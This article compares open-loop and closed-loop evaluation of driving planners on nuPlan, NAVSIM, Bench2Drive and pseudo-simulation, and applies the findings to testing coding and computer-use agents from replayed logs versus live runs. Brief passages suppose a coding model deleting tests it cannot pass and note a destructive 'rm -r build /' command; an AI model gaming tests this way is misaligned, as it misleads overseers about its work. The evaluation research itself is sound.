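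The planners PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid have identical closed-loop scores, but their open-loop scores are 42 and 84. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each proposed path before it receives a new one. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and applies a learned adjustment to the rest to make it more like human driving, so the car drives the same way. When the researchers applied the adjustment to the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

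The gap also depends on how much the situation requires of the driver. Karnchanachari and colleagues break down the scores of their own version of Urban Driver by situation. Converted to a scale of 100, its scores when the car was stationary in traffic were 97 in open loop and 94 in non-reactive closed loop. At the start of a right turn, the open-loop score was 87 and the closed-loop score was 14. The overall open-loop average of 90 hid the poor closed-loop performance on turns, much as the average steering error did in CARLA.

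### The same human drive in different traffic

In the table's log-replay row, the car attempts the same path every time, so differences in score come from the test and not the planner. The open-loop score is 100 by definition. In non-reactive traffic, the score is 94, partly because the controller sometimes lets the simulated car drift from its path. In reactive traffic, the score drops to 80. The human driver fitted the manoeuvre to the surrounding traffic, which now behaves differently. Log replay can't adapt, so a drive that was originally safe can end in a collision.

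Later planners that learn from recordings show a similar drop. According to *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner scores 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with IDM traffic, while CaRL's own planner, which learns by driving in the simulator, scores 91.3 and 90.6. So the advantage that hand-written rules had over learned planners in 2023 was not inevitable. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that planners trained on recordings come to rely on correlations between other cars' positions and the right action that break down when the other cars react.

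But the simulator causes part of the drop. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars that interact most with the tested car with cars controlled by a model trained on real traffic. These learned cars often make room at junctions, for instance, while IDM cars do not. On a different set of nuPlan scenarios, the replayed human drive scored 76 with IDM traffic and 94 with learned traffic. Diffusion Planner rose from 83 to 88, and PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 91. On a harder set, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner 75 to 69 with IDM traffic but lost 67 to 76 with learned traffic.

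The learned traffic imitates recorded traffic, and cars that interact little with the tested car still follow their recordings, which probably favours a replay of the human's driving. A closed-loop test can also misrank two planners if its simulated drivers behave unrealistically. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one planner's score ranges from about 10 to about 38 depending on which simulated drivers are around it. Some sub-scores still compare the planner with the human recording, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that they penalise planners that don't imitate the human, however well they drive.

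### Collisions that the replay causes

If the tested car brakes a little earlier than the human driver did, a replayed car behind it continues at its recorded speed and hits it. *NuPlan* attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to such non-reactive traffic. That claim comes from *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which tested a learned planner on recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. The paper counted only errors caused by the planner and excluded replay artefacts, which it said "dominate the total errors". It did not report the number of artefacts.

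*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested one learned planner with replayed traffic and then with reactive cars controlled by a neural network. Other cars hit the planner's car from behind 60 times in replay and twice in the reactive simulation. If the reactive simulation is right, replay overestimated these collisions by a factor of 30. On inspection, some of the 60 revealed a real fault, because the planner's car had failed to set off at a green light and the car behind had run into it. In others, the planner's car was only a little slower than the human driver had been.

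Replay also hid failures. Bergamini and colleagues recorded 32 cases of passiveness, in which the car failed to move when it should have, with replayed traffic and 124 with reacting traffic. Some of the additional cases had ended in rear collisions under replay, but not enough to explain the whole increase. The planner had learned to set off from an intersection when nearby cars moved. In the replay, those cars always moved on time because they were following a recording in which the human driver had moved too. With reacting traffic, the planner stayed still when nearby cars waited.

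The figure of 124 may be too high, because Bergamini and colleagues found the same flaw in their simulated drivers, and some standoffs may have occurred where real drivers would have started moving. Still, developers could not have found the planner's flaw by replay, because the recorded traffic kept providing the cue it needed to move.

NuPlan's designers deal with false collisions by not penalising the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stationary. This excuses the planner for collisions caused by the replay, but also for those caused by its own needless braking, unless poor progress or discomfort lowers its score. The rule doesn't remove every artefact. Dauner and colleagues note that objects can appear suddenly in front of the car when a planner drives faster than the human did.

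### What carries over to coding agents

Averaging over many easy steps is also a problem when testing coding agents, as is penalizing valid alternatives. An agent's run contains many file listings and searches that almost any model gets right, like the moments when a car waits in traffic, and a few edits that decide the outcome. A developer who tests only single steps could also do something similar to CARLA's jolted recordings by including prefixes that contain a mistake and measuring whether the candidate corrects it.

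Replayed tool outputs can reveal answers, as the replayed neighbours did. Suppose the older model in the `page_count` example had added a test for 40 products, and the recorded report shows that test failing. The candidate, which had not accounted for that case, reads the report and fixes its own edit. In live use, it would not have had this hint because the test would not exist.

The correlations themselves don't transfer to coding agents, because driving is continuous and commands are discrete. A planner that updates its path ten times a second takes 150 steps in a 15-second scenario, and a slight bias in each step adds up and puts the car in the wrong lane. A coding agent's small deviations, such as listing a folder's files in a different order, often have no effect. Others can be destructive. The command `rm -r build/` deletes one folder, but with one extra space, `rm -r build /` also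 targets the entire disk. An average error is at least meaningful for steering angles, because the difference between two angles can be measured, but there is no comparable distance between commands.

A collision in nuPlan results in a final score of zero, whereas coding agents can undo many of their mistakes. Driving results may therefore exaggerate the harm of a single error in ordinary coding work. They are a better guide to actions that an agent cannot undo, such as sending an email.

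A coding agent can also usually inspect the state before it acts again. It can reread a file or rerun the tests, and the files don't change in the meantime, whereas a car keeps moving while its planner calculates. But these checks help only if their outputs are genuine. In nuPlan, the planner always receives its own car's actual position in the simulation, even when the other traffic is replayed. In a full replay, a coding agent that rereads a file it has just edited gets the older model's version instead. The closest counterpart to non-reactive traffic would be a test that runs the agent's commands on real files and replays only the responses of outside services.

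Driving researchers need a model of human behaviour to run closed-loop simulations, and the results for replayed human drives show how much the scores depend on that model. Developers of coding agents can often avoid this problem by running the actual compiler and tests. They still need a model of human behaviour when other people take part in the work, for instance when a colleague edits the same files or the user changes the request halfway through.

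## Newer driving tests that predict closed-loop scores better

Open-loop scores in CARLA and nuPlan predicted driving performance poorly, largely because they measured how far a plan was from a human's path. Newer open-loop tests estimate what would happen if the car followed the plan, and one also places the car where it might have ended up after a mistake. These tests rank planners in much the same order as closed-loop simulation does, but they are less useful for predicting how often a planner will fail.

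### Scoring a plan by its consequences

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, built on recordings from nuPlan. The planner receives the car's sensor data, its speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight on or right, and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark simulates the car following that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is open-loop because the planner gets no new input during the four seconds and cannot change its plan.

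The score for each scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 if it doesn't.
- EP (progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from the planner PDM-Closed.
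- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would at any moment hit something within a set time by keeping its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on how abruptly the car accelerates and brakes.

A smooth plan that keeps a safe distance and achieves 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92, even if the human driver chose another lane. If the car comes too close to another vehicle, the score drops to 0.5. If it causes a crash with that vehicle, the score is 0, however closely the plan followed the human's path.

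The designers also removed easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that just kept its speed and direction scored 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human driver. They dropped every scene where this car scored above 80, and every scene where the human scored below 80, which was often due to faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the simple car scored 22 and the human 95. A developer could similarly drop logged coding steps where an obvious action, such as opening the file the user named, is enough.

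*NAVSIM* compared its new score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners. The new score correlated better with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement arises because the NAVSIM score is a simplified version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The agreement was weaker for 15-second simulations than for 4-second ones, as one would expect if errors accumulate after the plan ends.

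### Eight methods on two benchmarks

A comparison with a separately designed closed-loop benchmark is a harder test. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, where the planner controls the car throughout and the other cars react to it. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that finishes a route but runs one red light scores 70. The success rate counts only the routes completed without any infraction.

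Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods on both benchmarks:

| Method | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM no-collision score | NAVSIM progress score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
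| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. For distance from the human path, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 over seven methods. A shorter distance is supposed to be better, so a perfect predictor would reach −1, and −0.36 is in the right direction but weak. Recalculating the correlation from the seven published pairs gives only −0.14.

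The two correlations come from different samples, and the one for path distance uses a stricter version of Bench2Drive's scoring. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both samples. NAVSIM ranks these three in the same order as their closed-loop scores, and path distance ranks them in reverse.

With only eight methods, both correlations are uncertain. A standard approximation, which is rough for samples this small, gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90. The interval for the correlation of −0.36 is about −0.88 to 0.54, so these data alone can't rule out that path distance is a good predictor too. The evidence against path distance comes more from the earlier studies in CARLA and nuPlan.

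The benchmarks also use different data. NAVSIM uses camera images from real cities, and Bench2Drive uses computer graphics. Wang and colleagues tried to match each method's configuration across the two but acknowledge that training data and network designs may still differ. Guan and colleagues advise against comparing results across protocols that are not aligned. The ranking of methods holds up well despite these differences, which is encouraging, but perhaps partly because newer methods tend to be better at everything.

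SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It ranks third on NAVSIM score but fifth on driving score, where Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 overtake it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which NAVSIM barely penalises and Bench2Drive can penalise as slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress than either of those methods in their NAVSIM results, and the version of Bench2Drive used for the table reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Random variation doesn't obviously explain the drop either, since SafeDrive trails the two methods by 7 and 9 points and a method's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs.

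Reweighting NAVSIM's parts would not fix this inversion, because SafeDrive beats both methods on collisions, drivable area, time to collision and progress. The progress score alone has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score. The collision score's is only 0.45, because the methods' collision scores are almost equal. Wang and colleagues found that the product of the collision, drivable-area and progress scores predicts the order as well as the full formula. They chose this shorter formula after seeing the eight results, so it needs testing on other methods.

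### Ranking and calibration

A test can put models in the right order and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its numbers don't match the rates it is supposed to forecast. Suppose three candidate coding agents misbehave in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of runs, and a test reports 1%, 2% and 4%. The correlation is perfect, but each forecast is ten times the true rate. A developer could use the test to choose between the three candidates, but would need to know about the factor of ten to use it in deciding whether the best one is safe enough to release.

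The eight driving methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions in NAVSIM, but their success rates in Bench2Drive range from 16% to 70%. The NAVSIM score is an average over four-second scenes with replayed traffic, and it covers only collisions that the car caused. Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if the car completes it without any infraction, in traffic that reacts. Because the two metrics measure different things, the gap between them is not a forecasting error, but it does show that a NAVSIM score of 98 doesn't mean the car drives safely 98% of the time.

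One figure can't be converted into the other by treating a route as a series of independent four-second scenes, each with the measured chance of avoiding a collision. All three systems drove the same routes, but matching their success rates would require 81 scenes per route for UniAD, 24 for SparseDriveV2 and 171 for SafeDrive.

The full NAVSIM score is not much easier to convert into a closed-loop score. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt are 0.3 points apart in NAVSIM, but their closed-loop success rates are 31% and 50%. Wang and colleagues recommend regularly recalibrating open-loop scores against methods that have been tested both ways. Recalibration can correct an error that all methods share, but not a difference between methods like this one.

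### Preparing the car's possible mistakes in advance

NAVSIM always starts from the human driver's position, so it doesn't test whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage for this purpose. They prepare it before they test any planner:

1. They take a recorded scene and find the human driver's position four seconds later.
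2. Around that position, they mark other places where a car could be by then. These are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road.
3. They give each place a plausible direction and recent motion, borrowed from a similar human drive, and discard places where the car would already be breaking a rule.
4. They reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the recording and render what the car's cameras would show from each remaining place.

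The test itself then takes two stages. In the first, the planner proposes a four-second path from the real recording, and a simulation gives that path a score, s₁, and an endpoint, x̂. In the second, the planner proposes a new path from every prepared starting point xᵢ, and each proposal receives its own score. The weight of each second-stage score depends on how close its starting point is to x̂:

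wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²).

The test divides these weights by their sum, takes the weighted average of the second-stage scores, s₂, and multiplies it by s₁. The constant σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If distances are in metres, then at the default setting (σ² = 0.1) a starting point half a metre from the endpoint has a weight of 0.29 before the division, and one a metre away has a weight of 0.007. The test therefore judges a planner that drifts to the left mainly on how it continues from a starting point on the left.

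Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation's combined score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The linear correlation was 0.89, so the combined score accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8). The best single-stage score had a correlation of 0.83 (R² = 0.7). Pseudo-simulation calls the planner 13 times per scene on average, about a sixth as many as the 80 calls in an eight-second closed-loop run. With about three prepared starting points per scene, the correlation was still above 0.85.

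The improvement over a single stage is useful but modest, and some of it may come from tuning, since the researchers chose σ and the method of combining the stages by looking at these correlations. R² also doesn't measure calibration, because it is computed after fitting the best straight line between the two scores. Pseudo-simulation scores are typically lower than closed-loop scores because the prepared starting points expose failures that a planner might not encounter on its own.

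The planners in this comparison received the exact positions of the surrounding traffic, so the correlation doesn't test the rendered images. Cao and colleagues tested the images with a planner trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 on the real recordings, 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views and 44.2 from the displaced starting points, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar positions. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing, which is worthwhile only if many planners reuse the scene. The researchers have not compared their scores with driving on real roads.

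### A coding counterpart

A similar but untested design for coding agents would use prepared repository states around a logged run. In the `page_count` example, the developer could take the log up to the first edit and prepare several versions of the project: one with the correct rounding, one that adds 1 to the result, one with a syntax error and one with a test deleted. The candidate would first make its own edit from the logged state. It would then continue from each prepared version, and the developer would give more weight to versions resembling the one the candidate's edit had produced.

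Measuring that resemblance would be difficult because two edits can differ by a few characters and behave very differently. Comparing which tests pass would be more meaningful, but if the project tests only 41 products, the correct edit and the edit that adds one would pass the same tests.

Another problem is that the weights always add up to one, so the test gives a seemingly reliable score even when the candidate's state is far from everything the developer prepared. If the candidate had deleted the whole folder, the nearest prepared version would still determine the result. A coding version of the test should therefore report how often no prepared state is close to the candidate's.

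The candidate would also start from a history it did not write, and might treat another model's edit more critically than its own. Two short stages can test how the candidate responds to a mistake it has just made, but many failures take longer to appear, as they did in the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. A second stage long enough to reveal them would use nearly as many resources as a live run.

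### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

Another way to improve an open-loop score is to change which recorded moments count most. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of one driving network on long CARLA routes with complex traffic. They first tried two measures that had worked relatively well in the 2018 study of steering networks. The first measure, which sorts actions into coarse classes and counts the mismatches, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, while the second, which counts errors of more than 10%, had a correlation of 0.56.

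Aich and colleagues' own measure multiplies each error by the network's uncertainty at that moment. They estimate the uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary. The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, 0.08 above the best older measure. It reached 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks, which takes more computation. NAVSIM's score did worse in these tests than it had on nuPlan. They suggest that its assumptions about other traffic fit CARLA less well.

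Many of the 82 variants are the same network at different points in its training, or with parts deliberately disabled, so they are not 82 independent designs. The researchers also tried their measure on small remote-controlled vehicles. In short staged tests with traffic lights and moving obstacles, it had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. On longer outdoor routes, it was the best predictor of success, but the plain average error predicted the driving score better.

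For a coding agent, a developer could sample the candidate's next action several times at each logged step and give more weight to the steps where the samples disagree. Those steps would probably include more of the edits that determine whether a run succeeds, and fewer file listings. However, this method would give little weight to errors that the candidate makes consistently, such as deleting a failing test every time, because the samples would all agree.

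### When one model family improves

Most of the studies so far compared planners of different designs. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a single design at the self-driving company Waymo. They trained 84 networks of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving, with computing budgets that varied by more than a factor of 100. Their open-loop measure was the loss, which is lower when a network assigns a higher probability to the movements road users actually made.

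The researchers then adapted a series of these networks to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users followed their recorded paths, and others reacted to the car. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. As training compute grew, the loss and the number of failures both fell, following curves of the same form. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because the planners those studies compared also differed in architecture, size and training objective.

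The result depends partly on the set-up. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress, and the loss is also lower when a network drives more like a human. The researchers used closed-loop simulations to adjust each network's assertiveness, so that all the networks drove too fast or too slowly in similar proportions. A developer without those simulations could compare networks only by their loss, and two networks with similar losses might fail at different rates because one drives more boldly. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of budgets is too small to establish a law for closed-loop failures.

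Other studies of a single design give mixed results. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop errors and closed-loop rates of collisions and completed journeys all followed similar curves as the training data grew. The results for reversing were noisy because reversing was rare, and rare misbehaviour by coding agents would present the same problem.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples and found a clearer split between open-loop and closed-loop results. The open-loop error fell by about 12% with each doubling of the data. In closed-loop simulation, efficiency and navigation also kept improving, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. A developer who extrapolated safety from the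 open-loop error would have been too optimistic. However, the closed-loop test had only 100 scenarios, and Zheng and colleagues note that its conditions did not fully match those of the open-loop test.

Small open-loop gains can also disappear in closed loop. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) removed 86% of the parameters from a network that predicts the movements of other road users, and its average prediction error rose from 0.60 to 0.64 metres. When the same planner used each network's predictions to drive, it scored 0.85 with the smaller network and 0.82 with the larger one. With only 50 scenes, this difference could be chance, but the more accurate predictions showed no sign of helping.

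Successive versions of a coding model only partly resemble Waymo's case. Checkpoints from a single training run and models of different sizes trained by the same recipe resemble it closely. But a new release may differ in its training data, its reinforcement learning tasks or the way it calls tools. Baniodeh and colleagues blame differences of this kind for the earlier disagreements.

The analogy is even weaker for misbehaviour. Waymo's networks learned from human drivers who rarely crash, so a network that imitates them better should crash less. A coding model trained to make tests pass could choose the right next edit more often at logged steps and also become more likely to delete a test it cannot pass.

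A developer can check how far the resemblance goes by testing several past versions in both open and closed loop. If the results from the first three versions predict the fourth's closed-loop score well, the developer has some reason to trust the same method for the fifth. With so few versions, however, the check can expose an unreliable trend more easily than it can confirm a reliable one.

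## Recorded agent runs compared with live continuations

A coding agent's live run can diverge from its recording at the next command, and driving data can't show how often that happens. Gonuguntla measured this by rebuilding the state partway through recorded SWE-bench runs and letting a model continue live. When a different model took over early, at least 92% of the remaining recorded steps no longer matched the live run. The models were too weak to reveal much about failure rates. Experiments with stronger coding agents fill part of that gap. In those experiments, a forecast from logs was too high or too low by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

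### How the forks worked

Gonuguntla studied routers, programs that send each request, or each step of a run, to the cheapest model that can handle it. Developers usually test routers on logged outputs. If the router switches models at step 10, they look up what the second model did in its own logged run and assume that the rest of the switched run would have gone the same way. A developer who replays an old model's log to a candidate model makes a similar assumption.

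The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with a limit of 50 steps per run. Each model attempted sets of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three settings: tasks of all difficulties, easy tasks, and easy tasks with a reminder of the step limit. For each recorded run, Gonuguntla then did the following:

1. Choose two fork points, at 30% and 70% of the run's length.
2. Start a fresh container and rerun the recorded commands up to the fork.
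3. Give the continuing model the recorded conversation up to that point.
4. Let the other model continue to the end, and separately let the same model do so.

The same-model continuation is the control. It measures how far a run drifts from its recording when the model is unchanged, so only drift beyond that amount is an effect of changing the model. The experiment took about 900 runs.

Gonuguntla checked the rebuilt states by comparing return codes, the numbers that commands return when they finish. The codes matched for 99.99% of 11,702 rerun commands. This check is lenient because two different test reports can have the same return code. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* used a stricter check that also compared the printed output and the changed files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) found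 that even a snapshot that passes an identity check can omit hidden state, such as the position of a random-number generator. But Gonuguntla rebuilt the states for swaps and controls in the same way, so rebuilding errors can't easily explain a difference between the two groups.

### How much of each recording stayed valid

Replay validity is the share of recorded actions after the fork that the live continuation repeats before it first diverges. If 20 recorded actions follow the fork and the continuation repeats the first five, replay validity is 25%. Edit distance compares the two full command sequences and ranges from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

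| Recorded model | Fork | Continuing model | Forks | Runs that diverged | Edit distance | Replay validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30% | 4B (control) | 88 | 96% | 0.67 | 27% |
| 4B | 30% | 14B | 88 | 100% | 0.94 | 3% |
| 4B | 70% | 4B (control) | 91 | 90% | 0.49 | 63% |
| 4B | 70% | 14B | 90 | 99% | 0.75 | 34% |
| 14B | 30% | 14B (control) | 90 | 53% | 0.23 | 74% |
| 14B | 30% | 4B | 90 | 98% | 0.90 | 8% |
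| 14B | 70% | 14B (control) | 90 | 50% | 0.16 | 86% |
| 14B | 70% | 4B | 90 | 83% | 0.61 | 39% |

After an early swap, about three quarters of the continuations departed from the recording at their first action. The controls did so in 35% of forks for the 4B model and 6% for the 14B model. Later forks preserved more of the recording, partly because much of the work was already done.

The controls differ from each other almost as much as some of them differ from the swaps. Both models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token and should in principle repeat itself. The 14B model often did, but the 4B model, which ran in a different compressed number format, departed from its own recording in more than 90% of forks. In the 4B model's early forks, 97% of recorded steps became invalid after a swap, but 73% became invalid with no swap at all. Without the control,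 a developer would have blamed the swap for the full 97%. Divergence without a swap is likely to be even greater at higher temperatures, where the model picks tokens partly at random.

### A nearly correct total made of wrong predictions

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the outcome of a switch. The predictor stitches two logs together: it takes the receiving model's own recorded run on the same task and assumes that the switched run will end the same way. For the 178 forks in which the 14B model took over from the 4B model, the results were:

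| | Switched run succeeded | Switched run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Logs predicted success** | 0 | 2 |
| **Logs predicted failure** | 3 | 173 |

The predicted success rate was 1.1% and the actual rate was 1.7%, so the prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The predicted failure rate of 98.9% was proportionally closer to the actual 98.3%. The predictor was also right about 97% of individual runs, but it missed all three real successes, and both of the successes it predicted were failures.

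The totals are close because they depend only on the number of successes, not on which runs succeeded, so two false successes nearly cancel three missed ones. The 97% agreement is no more informative, since always predicting failure would have been right 98% of the time.

A developer who needs only an overall rate can accept errors that cancel out, provided they also cancel out for the next model, and nothing in these data suggests that they would. A developer who wants to know which tasks the candidate will fail, or to read the failures and fix their cause, would have learned nothing from the stitched logs. A table like the one above reveals the canceling errors, but making one requires live results for the same cases.

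Five cases are few, and they aren't independent. Two of the three missed successes were the same task, forked at 30% and at 70%. The predictor uses one logged run for both forks of a task, so the two false successes probably come from a single run. Three successes in 178 runs are also compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 5%, so the close match between the totals may be luck. The predicted code changes provide somewhat broader evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity to the changes that the switched runs produced was between 0.00 and 0.11. When Gonuguntla used a model's log to predict the same model's continuation, the similarity was 0.31 for the 4B model and 0.53 for the 14B model.

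### What weak models and exact matching leave open

The two models solved between 0 and 3% of the tasks, which limits what the experiment can show about outcomes, including the noise floor. The outcome never changed in 359 same-model continuations, but outcomes would rarely change anyway when a model nearly always fails.

Outcomes are much noisier for a competent agent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an agent that solved 68% of its runs attempted 150 SWE-bench tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time, 28 never, and 45 only some of the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured the same instability from the middle of a run. Its agents handled refunds and stock in a simulated online shop, where the researchers could restore any state and check that every output was reproduced byte for byte. They took 143 recorded runs, restored each one to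 just before its first irreversible action, repeated that action and let the same agent continue five times. They kept a run only if at least four of the five continuations ended like the original. This excluded 24 of 65 successes and 16 of 78 failures, even though they had chosen only failures that the agent tended to repeat from a fresh start. One logged outcome per task is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether a new model has changed the results.

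Exact matching, by contrast, makes the recordings look less useful than they are. Gonuguntla compared commands as strings, so running the whole test suite counts as a departure from running one test file, even if both reveal the same bug. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of 143,209 runs, finds that agents with nearly equal success rates can differ reproducibly in how they work. A replay validity of 3% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the recorded outputs would mislead the new model. For example, if the model reads the same two files in the opposite order, a replay that looks up outputs by command still returns the right text, but one that returns them in recorded order does not.

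Switching models partway through a run also differs from testing a release. In a full replay, the candidate starts at step one, so it has more of the recording left to follow than a model that takes over at the 30% fork. But two successive versions of a coding model may behave more alike than Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which would keep the recording valid for longer.

### Failure rates with stronger coding agents

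Few experiments rebuild an agent's state and continue the run live. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored an executable intermediate state and continued running the same agent from it, and the other found three.

The best data on competent coding agents come from *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired a cheaper model with a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, and had each take over from the other on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They switched models at one of seven step counts, chosen so that 5% to 50% of the first model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended by then. The receiving model inherited the edited files and, in the standard version, the full transcript. The researchers also ran every model alone on the same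 tasks.

They were studying the cost of switching and did not test a log-based predictor, but their results contain everything needed to do so. The stitched-log forecast for a switched run is simply the receiving model's failure rate when it works alone. The table compares this with the failure rate after a live switch, on tasks where the first model was still working at the switch point and averaged over the seven points:

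| Switch | Forecast from the receiving model's own runs | Failure rate after a live switch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 20.8% | 30.8% | 1.5× too low |
| Luna to Sol | 16.3% | 32.5% | 2.0× too low |
| Opus to Haiku | 45.4% | 34.4% | 1.3× too high |
| Sol to Luna | 36.4% | 19.0% | 1.9× too high |

The forecast is too optimistic when a stronger model continues a weaker model's work and too pessimistic when a weaker model continues a stronger model's work. A developer who averaged over both cases would see much smaller errors, because these errors would also partly cancel.

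A developer testing a new release might fork the old model's runs and let the candidate continue them live. The forks measure how often the candidate fails after inheriting another model's work, but the developer wants to know how often it will fail when it works alone. If Opus were the candidate and Haiku its predecessor, the forks would give a failure rate of 30.8% instead of 20.8%. So even a test with real containers and real tool outputs can overestimate a better model's failure rate by 1.5× to 2×. The error should be smaller for successive releases, which are usually closer in ability than these pairs.

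Ganz and colleagues also tried passing on the edited files without the transcript. The failure rate fell from 30.8% to 27.6% for Opus and from 32.5% to 20.3% for Sol. Sol's excess failures therefore came mostly from reading Luna's transcript, and Opus's mostly from something else, such as the state of the files. When the weaker model took over, removing the stronger model's transcript raised the failure rate. Always hiding the transcript doesn't remove the inherited influence, and it also makes the test less like a real run.

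The position of the fork also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* studied 47 failed runs and found in each a step from which the same model almost never succeeded, even with repeated new attempts. A fork after that step mainly measures damage done before the fork. Testing several forks per run would show this, but each added fork requires more live runs. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which varies how much a successor learns about an interrupted run, needed 2,172 live runs for 75 tasks and three models.

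These are all task failures. None of the experiments compares how often a candidate misbehaves in a full replay with how often it misbehaves in live runs.

### Recorded screens and live tasks

Researchers have many more paired scores for computer-use agents, which operate a phone, browser or desktop by looking at screenshots and clicking or typing. The open-loop score is step accuracy, the share of recorded steps at which the agent's next action matches the recorded one. The closed-loop score is the share of tasks it completes on a live device. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, report step accuracy on recorded phone tasks and live success in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a working Android system. They also introduce a semi-online score, SOP:

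| Model | Step accuracy | SOP score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4 | 5.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 56.1 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement on recorded steps | 59.0 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| The same model, trained by the semi-online method | 66.8 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
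| UI-S1-7B (fine-tuning, then the semi-online method) | 68.2 | 24.4 | 34.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 21.1 | 33.0 |

AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B are one point apart in step accuracy, but UI-S1-7B completes twice as many live tasks. Training on recorded steps raised Qwen's step accuracy by six points but its live success by less than one point.

SOP still uses recorded screens, but it keeps the model's own earlier actions and reasoning in the history instead of replacing them with the recorded ones. The run ends the first time the model's action doesn't match the recorded one. The score is the average of how much of each task the model completed before that point and the share of tasks it finished. AgentCPM-GUI-8B scores badly on SOP, as it does in live runs.

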